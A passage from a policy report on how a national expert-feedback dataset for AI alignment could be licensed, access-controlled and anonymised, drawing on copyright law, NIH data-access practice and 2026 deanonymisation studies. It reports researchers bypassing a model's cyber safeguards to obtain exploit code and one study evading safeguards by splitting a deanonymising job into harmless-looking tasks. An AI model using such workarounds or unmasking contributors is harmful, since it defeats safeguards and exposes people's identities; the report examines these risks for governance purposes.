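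Under the same arrangement, the looser licence would cover the question, ranking and written reason in the ibuprofen record, and the stricter one would cover answers A and B. But a reward model can't learn from "B is better than A" without the two answers. A company that wanted to train on the whole record would have to meet the stricter terms, so the looser licence on the ranking would be of little use to it. It could have its own model write new answers to the question, but it would then need a pharmacologist to rank them.

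It is less clear whom the model companies' terms bind. The PRISM researchers needed accounts to use the paid services, but someone who only downloads the dataset may have no agreement with OpenAI. A large developer that is also an OpenAI customer could still be bound through its own account. US law also gives no copyright to text that an AI wrote without a human author, so the non-commercial licence on the answers may not be backed by US copyright.

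A national sponsor could avoid this problem by getting written permission from the model companies before collecting any judgements. If they refused, it could use openly available models whose licences allow training on their answers. But experts would then be correcting those models' mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes of the best commercial ones. Asking experts to write the answers themselves would remove the licensing problem, but it would cost more, and developers would learn less about how models go wrong.

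### Can a copyright licence stop training?

Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, but not the idea or any facts in it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from another company's telephone directory, however much work had gone into collecting them. Nobody can copyright the fact that ibuprofen may weaken lisinopril's effect, and a bare choice of B over A is probably too short to protect.

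A collection of expert judgements may have a stronger claim to copyright than a collection of telephone numbers. In 1994 a US appeals court held that copyright protected a guide to used-car values because the figures were the editors' own estimates, based on professional judgement. A large set of experts' scores might get similar protection. The pharmacologist's written reason has the strongest claim, at least for its wording.

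Even where copyright exists, US law allows "fair use" without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the type of work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. If training on the dataset is fair use, the developer doesn't need the licence and can ignore its conditions. The standard Creative Commons licences state this.

US courts have so far reached different conclusions about AI training. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) summarises the rulings. In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies had made fair use of books, although one judge said that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal research service Westlaw to train a rival search tool.

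The Westlaw case is closer to an expert dataset than the book cases are. The summaries were short notes by legal specialists, much like the pharmacologist's written reason, and ROSS used them to build a product for the same customers. But the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, which produces new text, so its ruling may not apply to a chatbot developer. The market argument would also be weaker for a sponsor that gives its data away, since it has no sales to lose, and stronger for one that charges commercial users for licences.

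How a developer got its copy may also matter. Anthropic won on the question of training in one of the California cases, but separately paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. A company that downloaded the dataset from an official page would be in a better position than one that trained on a stolen copy.

### Contracts and strangers

A signed agreement avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on copyright. A laboratory can promise not to train a commercial model on the data, or not to show it to anyone outside a named team, even if the records are purely factual. It can also promise things that copyright never covers, such as deleting the data after two years.

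The best-known American case is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which again involved telephone listings. ProCD sold a directory on disc under a licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for paying customers. The appeals court enforced the licence against him even though it assumed that the listings had no copyright. It added that a contract generally binds only the people who make it, so the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street.

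Other courts have been less willing to let contracts add to copyright. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms of use by copying lyrics. The judges held that the claim was really about copying, which copyright law governs, and Genius did not own the copyright. A sponsor would therefore be unwise to rely on terms at the bottom of a download page. A negotiated, signed agreement that includes duties such as security and reporting, as well as a ban on copying, is more likely to hold.

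An access agreement binds only those who sign it, which is the main weakness of allies-only and restricted access. Suppose a laboratory in Toronto signs an agreement, an employee copies the records onto a personal drive, and a developer in Shenzhen later finds them on a file-sharing site. The sponsor has a contract claim against the laboratory but not against the developer, who signed nothing. Trade-secret law can apply to some outsiders who know that data was stolen, but only if the sponsor took reasonable steps to keep the data secret.

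## How would access limited to allies or vetted users be run?

An access agreement binds only those who sign it, so the sponsor would have to choose users carefully and keep checking on them. The US National Institutes of Health has done this for human genetic data since 2007. Its committees usually decide on applications within weeks, but they have been much weaker at judging security risks. The agency now refuses all applicants in China instead of vetting them individually.

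### One application, step by step

Suppose a professor of pharmacology in Leeds wants to use the dataset to study why models give bad advice about drug interactions. If the sponsor copied NIH's rules, the application would go like this:

1. The professor applies. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, a guide to the system that handles many of these requests, limits applications to permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher. Doctoral students can work on the project but can't apply.
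2. The professor sets out the aims, design and analysis plan, and lists the datasets needed. NIH's request form also asks for the name of any cloud provider and the security standard it meets.
3. A university official with the legal power to bind the institution confirms that the professor works there, and signs. Under NIH's guidebook for its repositories, staff must reject applications from personal email addresses such as Gmail accounts.
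4. A data access committee approves the request, rejects it or sends it back for changes.
5. The team uses the data for up to 12 months, on computers that meet a federal security standard.
6. To continue, the professor and the official prove their identities again and report any publications, inventions and breaches of the terms. Otherwise the team files a closing report and destroys the data.

A colleague at another university would normally have to submit a matching application, with the same title and research description.

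These steps establish that the applicant has a real job and that an institution will take responsibility for what happens. They show less about whose interests the applicant serves. A sponsor worried about rivals would also ask who owns the institution, who funds the project and what citizenship each team member holds. The Leeds professor might have a grant from a Chinese drug company and a doctoral student from Tehran, and the sponsor would need a rule for each case.

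### Who decides, and how quickly?

NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023 and approved around 78% of them, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO). In an earlier overview, NIH reported 20,272 approvals out of 30,374 requests since 2007, or 67%.

Applicants who are refused can correct the request and resubmit it. The most common reasons for refusal in NIH's guide are an inadequate ethics approval letter, a research plan that doesn't fit the conditions on the data, and mistakes about who holds which role on the project. The refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that the committees catch dangerous applicants.

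Decisions usually take weeks. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, a study whose data NIH holds, says to expect a committee's response within several weeks. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* gives three to nine weeks for data from three long-running health studies. In Britain, *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median of 28 days and a mean of 40, so a few slow committees raise the average. For data it already holds, the portal typically opens access within 24 hours of the applicant returning the signed agreement.

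Preparing the paperwork takes time too. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports an older survey of 80 researchers on how long their first NIH application took from start to finish. Thirty needed less than three months, and another 30 needed three to four months. If feedback on a model's mistakes stays useful for a year, a 28-day wait uses up 8% of that time, and a four-month wait uses up a third.

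*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of data access committee members around the world, found that 37% of committees require all members to process each request, and 41% need a unanimous decision. Most handle fewer than ten requests a month. An alignment dataset might not attract many more at first, so a small committee could cope if its members had time, but 71% of the members surveyed said their job descriptions did not explicitly include committee work.

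The NIH committees that review data requests mainly ask whether a project respects the conditions on the data and whether it could harm the people or groups the data describes. They used the same criteria for domestic and foreign applicants. *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general, found that NIH had not assessed the national security risk of giving foreign researchers access. In fiscal 2023, about 7% of requests came from countries of concern, almost all from China, and the committees approved them at about the same rate as other requests.

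In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject every new request from those countries. Officials told GAO that a few requests had raised doubts about applicants' identities. They also said that NIH received more than 2,500 such requests in an average year, that reviewing them took a lot of work, and that NIH would probably reject many of them anyway. A year later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred all institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. The notice, published on 2 April, took effect on 4 April. It also ended ongoing projects, a spokesperson said in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

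A sponsor that promised to judge every applicant individually could also end up banning applicants by country. Unless it pays for enough reviewers with security expertise, a ban will be the cheaper way to deal with difficult cases.

### Checking what users do

NIH relies heavily on users to report their own mistakes. It confirmed 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, and learned of them through progress reports, users' admissions and whistleblowers. Ten were only failures to cite the database in a publication. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* had earlier reported 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests, or about 0.1%.

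Those numbers may be low because users are careful or because NIH rarely checks. GAO found that NIH did not proactively check whether users encrypted the data or controlled who could access the servers. NIH replied that comprehensive reviews would be difficult given how much research it oversees.

Smaller programmes carry out more checks. For one study of child development, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, visits research sites at least once every two years to review their security. For restricted genetic data from its national health survey, the CDC lets researchers work only at a secure facility, and it won't release results that could identify someone or that don't match the approved question. It has approved only 12 requests for that data since fiscal 2018, though this may reflect low demand as well as strict rules.

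NIH runs a secure enclave for All of Us, its programme collecting health and genetic data from over a million Americans. Researchers must analyse the data on the programme's cloud platform. The programme runs random audits, and the platform sends an alert when an unauthorised researcher connects from abroad or someone moves a large amount of data.

Even so, the health department's inspector general found that NIH had not made sure the organisation running the data centre limited access properly, FedScoop reported. According to Digital Health Insights, the audit recommended stricter controls on staff working abroad and a control to prevent downloads of restricted data. The second recommendation suggests that some people could download data the system was designed to contain. A sponsor planning an enclave should have outsiders try to extract records before it admits any users.

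In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed minimum standards for any repository that holds sensitive data from research it funds. The repository would have to review each request before granting access, verify the requester's identity, restrict sharing with countries of concern and meet a security standard. A site that only asks users to register would not qualify.

### The order that shut off two AI models

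In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict two AI models by nationality, and as a result everyone lost access to them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme.

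The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The order nevertheless applied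 to citizens of allied countries such as Canada and Britain.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The company also disputed the reason for the order, since its tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it.

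The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again, but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

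The order's legal basis remained in dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long treated remote use of software as outside export law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A sponsor that holds its own dataset would not need export law to refuse someone access.

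Checking nationality would be much easier for a dataset than for a public chatbot, whose operator knows little about its hundreds of millions of users. A sponsor with 200 approved teams would already have every member's name, employer and citizenship, so it could suspend one group in an afternoon without interrupting the others' work.

Teams of mixed nationality would still suffer. If a laboratory in Boston lost its Canadian engineers' access overnight, the Americans might be unable to continue without them. The sponsor could avoid this by following the arrangement of 26 June, in which the government approved organisations and let each include its foreign staff. The sponsor would then have to trust those organisations to vet their own employees.

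Sudden changes also make access less valuable to allies. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the episode pushed users towards open models, including Chinese ones. They note that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released one the day after the order. That model must already have been in development, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of its release. But an ally that has lost access once has good reason to start collecting its own data. A notice period for non-emergency changes would reduce that risk with little burden on the sponsor.

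### Who counts as an ally?

An allies-only rule could depend on an institution's location, its ownership or each user's citizenship. NIH's 2025 bar uses location, while the June order used nationality. The table shows how three simple rules would treat plausible applicants if Britain, Singapore and the United States were partners and China were not.

| Applicant | Rule based on location | Rule based on nationality | Rule based on ownership |
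|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese researcher at a US university | Admit | Refuse | Admit |
| British engineer at a state university in Shanghai | Refuse | Admit | Refuse |
| British engineer at the Singapore office of a Shenzhen company | Admit | Admit | Refuse |

Location is the easiest criterion to check, but a company can get around the rule by opening an office in a partner country. An ownership rule would exclude that office, though the sponsor may have to trace shareholders through several countries. A nationality rule would exclude many people the sponsor's own laboratories depend on. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of technical staff at leading US laboratories. Some of them are now American citizens and others come from allied countries, so an allies-only rule would exclude fewer people than that figure suggests.

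Judging organisations by both location and ownership would probably work best, with employers responsible for vetting individuals. Even then, a multinational laboratory might have offices in London and Shanghai that share one computer system. The agreement would have to name the teams that may use the data and require the laboratory to keep everyone else out.

The sponsor must also choose between listing the countries it trusts and listing those it doesn't. NIH lists six countries whose institutions can't apply, so a university in Brazil or Kenya still can. An allies-only scheme would shut those universities out until their governments joined, even if nobody suspected them of anything.

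Data can leave the partner countries even if the staff using it do not. A German start-up, for example, might rent servers in a third country from an American cloud company. Asking applicants about their cloud providers, as NIH does, would reveal this, but the agreement should also specify where the servers may be and who may administer them.

Outsiders can benefit from allies-only data if a partner uses it to train an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Alibaba's Qwen. If the Singapore team trained its model on the sponsor's data and published the result, Alibaba could download the improved version without any organisation having broken the allies-only rule on the data.

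Britain's Alignment Project, the research fund introduced earlier, is an alliance of organisations as well as governments. The UK AI Security Institute lists the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes among its backers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund, and states that the money does not influence which projects the fund selects. A dataset run by such a coalition would likewise need to keep funders out of decisions about access, because a company that helped pay for the data might otherwise try to keep it from competitors.

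The fund supports projects worldwide, regardless of its backers' nationalities, and typically gives each £50,000 to £1 million. Neither the institute's page nor OpenAI's announcement mentions a duty to publish the results. A sponsor that gave researchers restricted data should settle publication terms in the agreement, since some will want to publish examples, test scores or trained models.

### May users release a model trained on the data?

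NIH currently forbids the public release of generative AI models trained on its restricted genetic data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats such a model as a "data derivative", subject to the same sharing limits as the data. Users may train one with approval, but they may share it only with approved collaborators and can't keep it when the project ends. In a request for public comment, NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause and explained that models may memorise the underlying data and leak it.

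The same rule would defeat much of the purpose of an alignment dataset. A company could train a medical assistant on the pharmacologist's corrections but could never offer it to patients. The privacy argument is also weaker, because a correction about ibuprofen describes two drugs, not a person's genes.

A more suitable rule would depend on how much a rival could learn from the model. A reward model is the closest substitute for the data, because a rival with a copy could score millions of its own answers without hiring a pharmacologist, so the sponsor should restrict it the same way as the data. A rival would learn less from an ordinary assistant trained with that reward model, since it would have to distil the assistant by asking a great many questions.

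Access terms are hardest to set for developers who publish their assistants for download. If the sponsor forbids publication, it will lose many academics and most developers of open models, but if it allows publication, rivals can copy much of the improved behaviour. The sponsor could allow publication of models trained on ordinary corrections and refuse it for any model trained on records such as the chemist's note about a nerve agent.

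An enclave with enough computing power would let the sponsor enforce such a rule, since users would have to ask before taking a model out. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 2025) directed the Department of Energy to set up something similar for science, combining federal scientific datasets with supercomputers and secure cloud systems that can train large models.

The order also requires the department to vet outside users to "the highest standards", set uniform rules for access and security, and write standard data-use and model-sharing agreements. The department must also decide who owns inventions from the work, including those from experiments directed by AI. A national alignment dataset would need almost the same rules and agreements, and its sponsor could reuse the department's text once it is written.

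The order doesn't define who should pass the vetting or set a deadline for the access rules. Its only instruction on foreign partners is that officials identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate". It did require the department to try to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem by 21 August 2026, and to submit its first annual report, covering users and partnerships among other things, by 24 November.

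Training inside a government enclave would suit universities better than leading AI companies, which may not want to put an unreleased model on someone else's computers. The sponsor might have to let a company download the dataset and rely on the contract.

### Is the control worth the cost?

Security rules cost small users the most. Since January 2025, users of NIH's restricted genetic data have had to confirm that their institution's computers meet the federal standard NIST SP 800-171. COGR, an association of US research institutions, describes it as much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance. A large university can build one compliant system and share it among many projects. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets*, for example, directs researchers to the university's secure environment, which they can reach only from devices the university manages. A three-person laboratory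 or an independent auditor would have to pay for a compliant system alone.

NIH's seniority rule also prevents doctoral students from applying without a professor. Such rules tend to exclude newcomers, who produced most of the extra research when access to engineered mice became easier.

The sponsor could cut these costs by running the enclave itself, so that an approved user needed little more than a login. AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, has urged NIH to cover enclaves in its policy and to promote fairer access. In FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict rules against China also calls for lower compliance costs for American researchers. A publicly funded enclave could meet both demands, although taxpayers would pay for the security.

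Funding can't get researchers in excluded countries access. NIH's bar cut them off from data on cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, including a cancer statistics database that scientists in China had used heavily. The benefit to the United States is less clear. According to NIH officials, none of the 40 confirmed violations involved a country of concern. But a foreign intelligence service that copied the data would be very unlikely to report it, and NIH wasn't carrying out the audits that might have detected the copying.

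The control a sponsor gains depends largely on how many users it has to monitor. Visiting each of 200 approved institutions every two years, as the CDC does for its child development study, would take about two visits a week. With 5,000 institutions, it would take nearly 50. A sponsor that wants thousands of users would therefore have to have them work in an enclave and monitor them mostly with software, or accept that it won't know what many of them do with the data.

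## What must contributing experts agree to, and can they stay anonymous?

Before they start, experts need to know who may use their work, where, and for what purposes. A sponsor that later wants to widen access has to ask them again. The sponsor can keep experts' names out of the dataset, but it can't promise them anonymity. In 2026 several teams used AI agents to identify scientists from published, anonymised interviews, for a few dollars or less per attempt. The defences that work best against such agents also remove some of the detail that makes expert feedback useful.

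### What consent has to cover

The pharmacologist behind P-0417 might be glad to help a university, indifferent to a chatbot company and strongly opposed to helping an army. Agreeing to "use in AI research" would settle none of this. A consent form would have to cover at least the following:

| Subject | What the expert needs to know |
|---|---|
| Users | Which kinds of organisation get the records, and whether they include the companies whose models the expert corrects |
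| Countries | Whether records may go abroad, and who decides which countries qualify |
| Purposes | Whether users may build commercial products, and whether armed forces, police or intelligence agencies may use the records |
| Duration | How long users may keep the records, and until when the expert can withdraw |
| Changes | Whether the sponsor can alter the terms, and whether it must ask first |
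| Identity | Which personal details the sponsor releases, and how easily someone could identify the expert anyway |

The consent form for PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' collection of rated conversations, handles several of these points well. Participants could read that the team would release their data publicly under a numeric code, that the data might leave Europe, and that they had 14 days to withdraw it. The form is weaker on how the data may be used. It describes research and doesn't mention commercial products, yet the licence on participants' own words allows commercial use, and the dataset's terms let users develop AI systems. Participants who read only the form might be surprised to find a company training a product on their comments.

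Consent to restricted access doesn't cover a later open release. Suppose the pharmacologist agreed to let 200 vetted teams read the notes, under contracts that banned attempts to identify contributors. People who download a public file make no such promise, so the pharmacologist would face a risk they hadn't agreed to. The sponsor would have to ask every contributor for new consent and leave out the records of anyone who refused or didn't reply. If 5,000 experts had contributed and 60% agreed, the dataset would lose the records of 2,000 experts. The losses would probably be heaviest in small fields, where experts are easiest to identify.

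A sponsor could avoid this by asking for permission to publish at the start, even if it planned to restrict access initially. But permission to publish doesn't imply permission for every narrower use. An expert might agree to publication because everyone would benefit, but object if a defence ministry were the only user. It would be safer to ask about each use separately and store the answers with the records.

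Contributors can't fully withdraw their entries once strangers hold copies, just as a government can't reverse publication. Kirk and colleagues offer to remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying a request, which is more generous than the 14-day limit in their form, but they can remove them only from their own copy.

Removing a contribution from a trained model is harder still. A reward model trained on 200,000 comparisons has no separate part that stores the pharmacologist's ranking, so the only sure way to remove the ranking's influence is to retrain the model without it. Few developers would do that for one contributor. An honest consent form would state that withdrawal prevents some future uses but doesn't undo past ones.

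### How mathematicians learned who had paid for their work

FrontierMath is a test of very hard, unpublished maths problems that Epoch AI created with more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the test, up from less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support that day. Some contributors apparently still didn't know about it in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

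OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

The mathematicians had worked under strict secrecy, without emailing problems or using online editors, to prevent leaks. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

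Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the LessWrong discussion and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder or the funder's access to the data. Epoch AI later added that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. Epoch told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI laboratory was paying.

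Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. One contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't be much more reassuring, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it. Other commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If its researchers can run the test whenever they like, they can try many small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score. Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the AI critic Gary Marcus called on OpenAI to explain how it had used the material.

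Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics, reported that six contributors hadn't known of OpenAI's privileged access and would have reconsidered taking part if they had, according to AINews. This account is second-hand and covers about a tenth of the group. The mathematicians should have been able to decide for themselves whether the test did more good by informing the public than harm by speeding up AI. One commenter on LessWrong thought it did, and may be right.

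Epoch has promised to give future contributors details of funding and data access before they take part. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page now discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

A national sponsor could run into the same problem if companies help pay for the dataset, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for Britain's Alignment Project. Before any expert starts work, the sponsor should name every funder and everyone who will get early access, and it should refuse any contract that would keep those facts from contributors. For a held-out test set, the written limits on use need to cover repeated testing as well as training.

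### Are the experts research subjects?

In the United States, regulations called the Common Rule protect people who take part in research at institutions that accept federal money. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must review any project that involves human subjects. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) explains when people who label data for AI count as subjects.

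Their answer depends on whether researchers collect information *about* the raters or only *from* them. The ibuprofen correction comes from the pharmacologist but is about two drugs, so writing it would not make the pharmacologist a human subject. The pharmacologist would become a human subject if the sponsor used the same records to compare how cautious older and younger doctors are.

Kaushik and colleagues support this distinction by noting that researchers often label data themselves, and nobody considers them subjects of their own research. A hired rater who does the same job should therefore count as part of the research team. Not every ethics committee agrees. Loyola University's guidance would cover almost any interview or survey that researchers intend to publish.

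The distinction leaves a loophole when one team collects judgements and releases them with coded identifiers, and a second team then studies the raters. Ethics review may not be required for either team, although a single team that did both would need it. In one case, researchers trained models on public datasets to predict which crowdworker had written each text. Kaushik and colleagues propose closing the loophole by making the Common Rule apply when researchers release information about people, as well as when they use or analyse it.

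A national dataset could easily fall into this gap, because its purpose is to supply other people's projects. The sponsor could ask for ethics review even if the rules don't require it. Some low-risk studies qualify for an exemption, which a review board must confirm. One ground for exemption is that disclosure wouldn't damage a participant's reputation or job prospects. That would be hard to show for an engineer who explains what is wrong with their employer's products.

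The difference between "about" and "from" matters less in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's top court ruled that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data, partly because they reflected the candidate's knowledge and judgement. The pharmacologist's written reason probably qualifies on the same grounds, even though it discusses only drugs.

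In 2025 the court added that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A dataset's legal status can therefore depend on how well AI agents identify people. If an agent can name the pharmacologist for a dollar, a recipient will struggle to argue that the data is anonymous.

Under the GDPR, a European sponsor would need a legal basis for using the records, and safeguards before sending them to most countries outside Europe. Experts could ask to see their data or have it erased, with some exceptions for research. If the sponsor relied on consent, experts could withdraw it at any time, so a 14-day withdrawal window would not be enough. Public bodies often rely on their public duties instead, but they still have to tell people what will happen to the data.

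### Employers, clients and pay

An expert may need someone else's permission to agree to the terms. Many employment contracts give the employer rights over work-related writing and forbid staff to reveal secrets. A security engineer who explains why an attack would succeed might be describing a fault that the employer hasn't fixed. Doctors and lawyers also owe confidentiality to patients and clients, who haven't consented. Removing a patient's name does little to hide their identity if only a handful of people have the disease.

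The sponsor could require invented cases and public knowledge, ask for the employer's written permission where a contract calls for it, and have a second specialist check each record for secrets. Using invented cases would make the records somewhat less realistic, because invented patients tend to have simpler problems than real ones.

Pay varies widely. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour. A commenter in the FrontierMath discussion, citing Epoch's job advertisements, put the fee at $300 to $1,000 a problem. Consent is less free if withdrawing costs money. PRISM's participants lost their pay for any stage they didn't finish. This is common in online studies, but it would be harsh for a specialist who learns halfway through that the project has a funder they object to.

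Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that raters have no guaranteed share of the profits from the models they improve. A sponsor that charged commercial users could pass some of that money on to raters, which would be hard to do if it gave the data away.

Somebody has to hold experts' names and bank details in order to pay them. Those files need their own protection, as shown by the lawsuits Mercor's contractors filed after its breach, which the next section covers.

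### How AI agents work out who wrote something

Removing an expert's name leaves many other clues to their identity. Suppose a country has 1,000 clinical pharmacologists. If the notes suggest that the writer specialises in kidney disease (one in ten), works in a particular region (one in ten) and trained abroad (one in five), only about two people fit, assuming these traits are unrelated. An unusual argument that also appears in one of their papers would show which of them wrote the notes. Finding that paper used to take an investigator time and specialist knowledge, but an AI agent can now search for it.

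Most of the evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic published on 4 December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used a language model to select the 24 scientists who mentioned published work. An agent with web search then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match.

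Li checked the best matches by hand and concluded that the agent had found the right publication for six of the 24. Some of these were dissertations, which identified the scientist because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six matches among the scientists, found by narrowing down the methods they described. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 33 scientists who had discussed past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest. None of these teams had the participants' real names to check against, so the matches are well-supported guesses.

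To get firmer numbers, Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked it to identify each person. It named 226 correctly, or 67%, and about 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym.

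Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went back to all 1,250 interviews. They counted a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, and found 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. At that rate, about 170 experts would be exposed in a dataset of 5,000.

They then built a test with known answers, using 822 real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. A language model wrote an invented interview for each person from facts on the web. The five best model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. For six of the set-ups, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence answers were correct, so an attacker could run the models on a large dataset and keep only those answers.

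Academics were the easiest to identify. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's employer, subject and publications are all online and together identify one person. Many of the specialists a national dataset needs have similar public records. All 822 people in the study had a public presence, though, so Wen and Li warn against applying their figures to the general population.

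No published study appears to have tried this on expert feedback. A single correction about ibuprofen contains far fewer clues than an interview about someone's career, and would identify almost nobody. Notes on unusual subjects could identify an expert, and so could the code P-0417, which lets a reader collect everything the pharmacologist wrote.

Being identified would do most experts little harm if their notes were only about drug interactions. But Li found that some scientists in the Anthropic interviews had criticised colleagues, doubted their own skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might forbid. An expert dataset could also reveal that a well-known doctor had preferred a dangerous answer.

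Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to public release and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the AI interviewer had assured the general workforce group that their answers would not be attributed to them personally. A sponsor should not make that promise about written reasons it intends to publish.

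### What the defences cost

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared defences on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. They applied each defence, repeated the attack, and measured how many useful facts survived, such as the link between a person's job and an opinion they had expressed. These are the results against GPT-5.4-mini, usually the strongest of the three attackers they used:

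| Defence | Interviews the attacker still identified (of 53) | Useful information left |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes names, places and similar details | 40 | 96% |
| A language model rewrites the text once, with brief instructions | 18 | 87% |
| A language model keeps rewriting until it can no longer infer personal traits | 12 | 66% |
| AURA finds the risky phrases and rewrites only those | 7 | 76% |
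| Differentially private rewriting, weak setting (ε = 140) | 10 | 59% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strong setting (ε = 10) | 0 | 0% |

The standard practice of removing names and places gave the least protection. AURA, the team's own method, offered the best compromise, but the attacker still identified about one person in eight.

Rewriting text to hide its author could remove more useful information from expert feedback than from interviews, because the exact terms that help identify an expert are often the ones a model needs to learn. For example, if a pharmacologist's correction about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril were changed to say "a blood pressure tablet" instead of "lisinopril", it would be too broad, because ibuprofen causes less trouble with some other blood pressure drugs.

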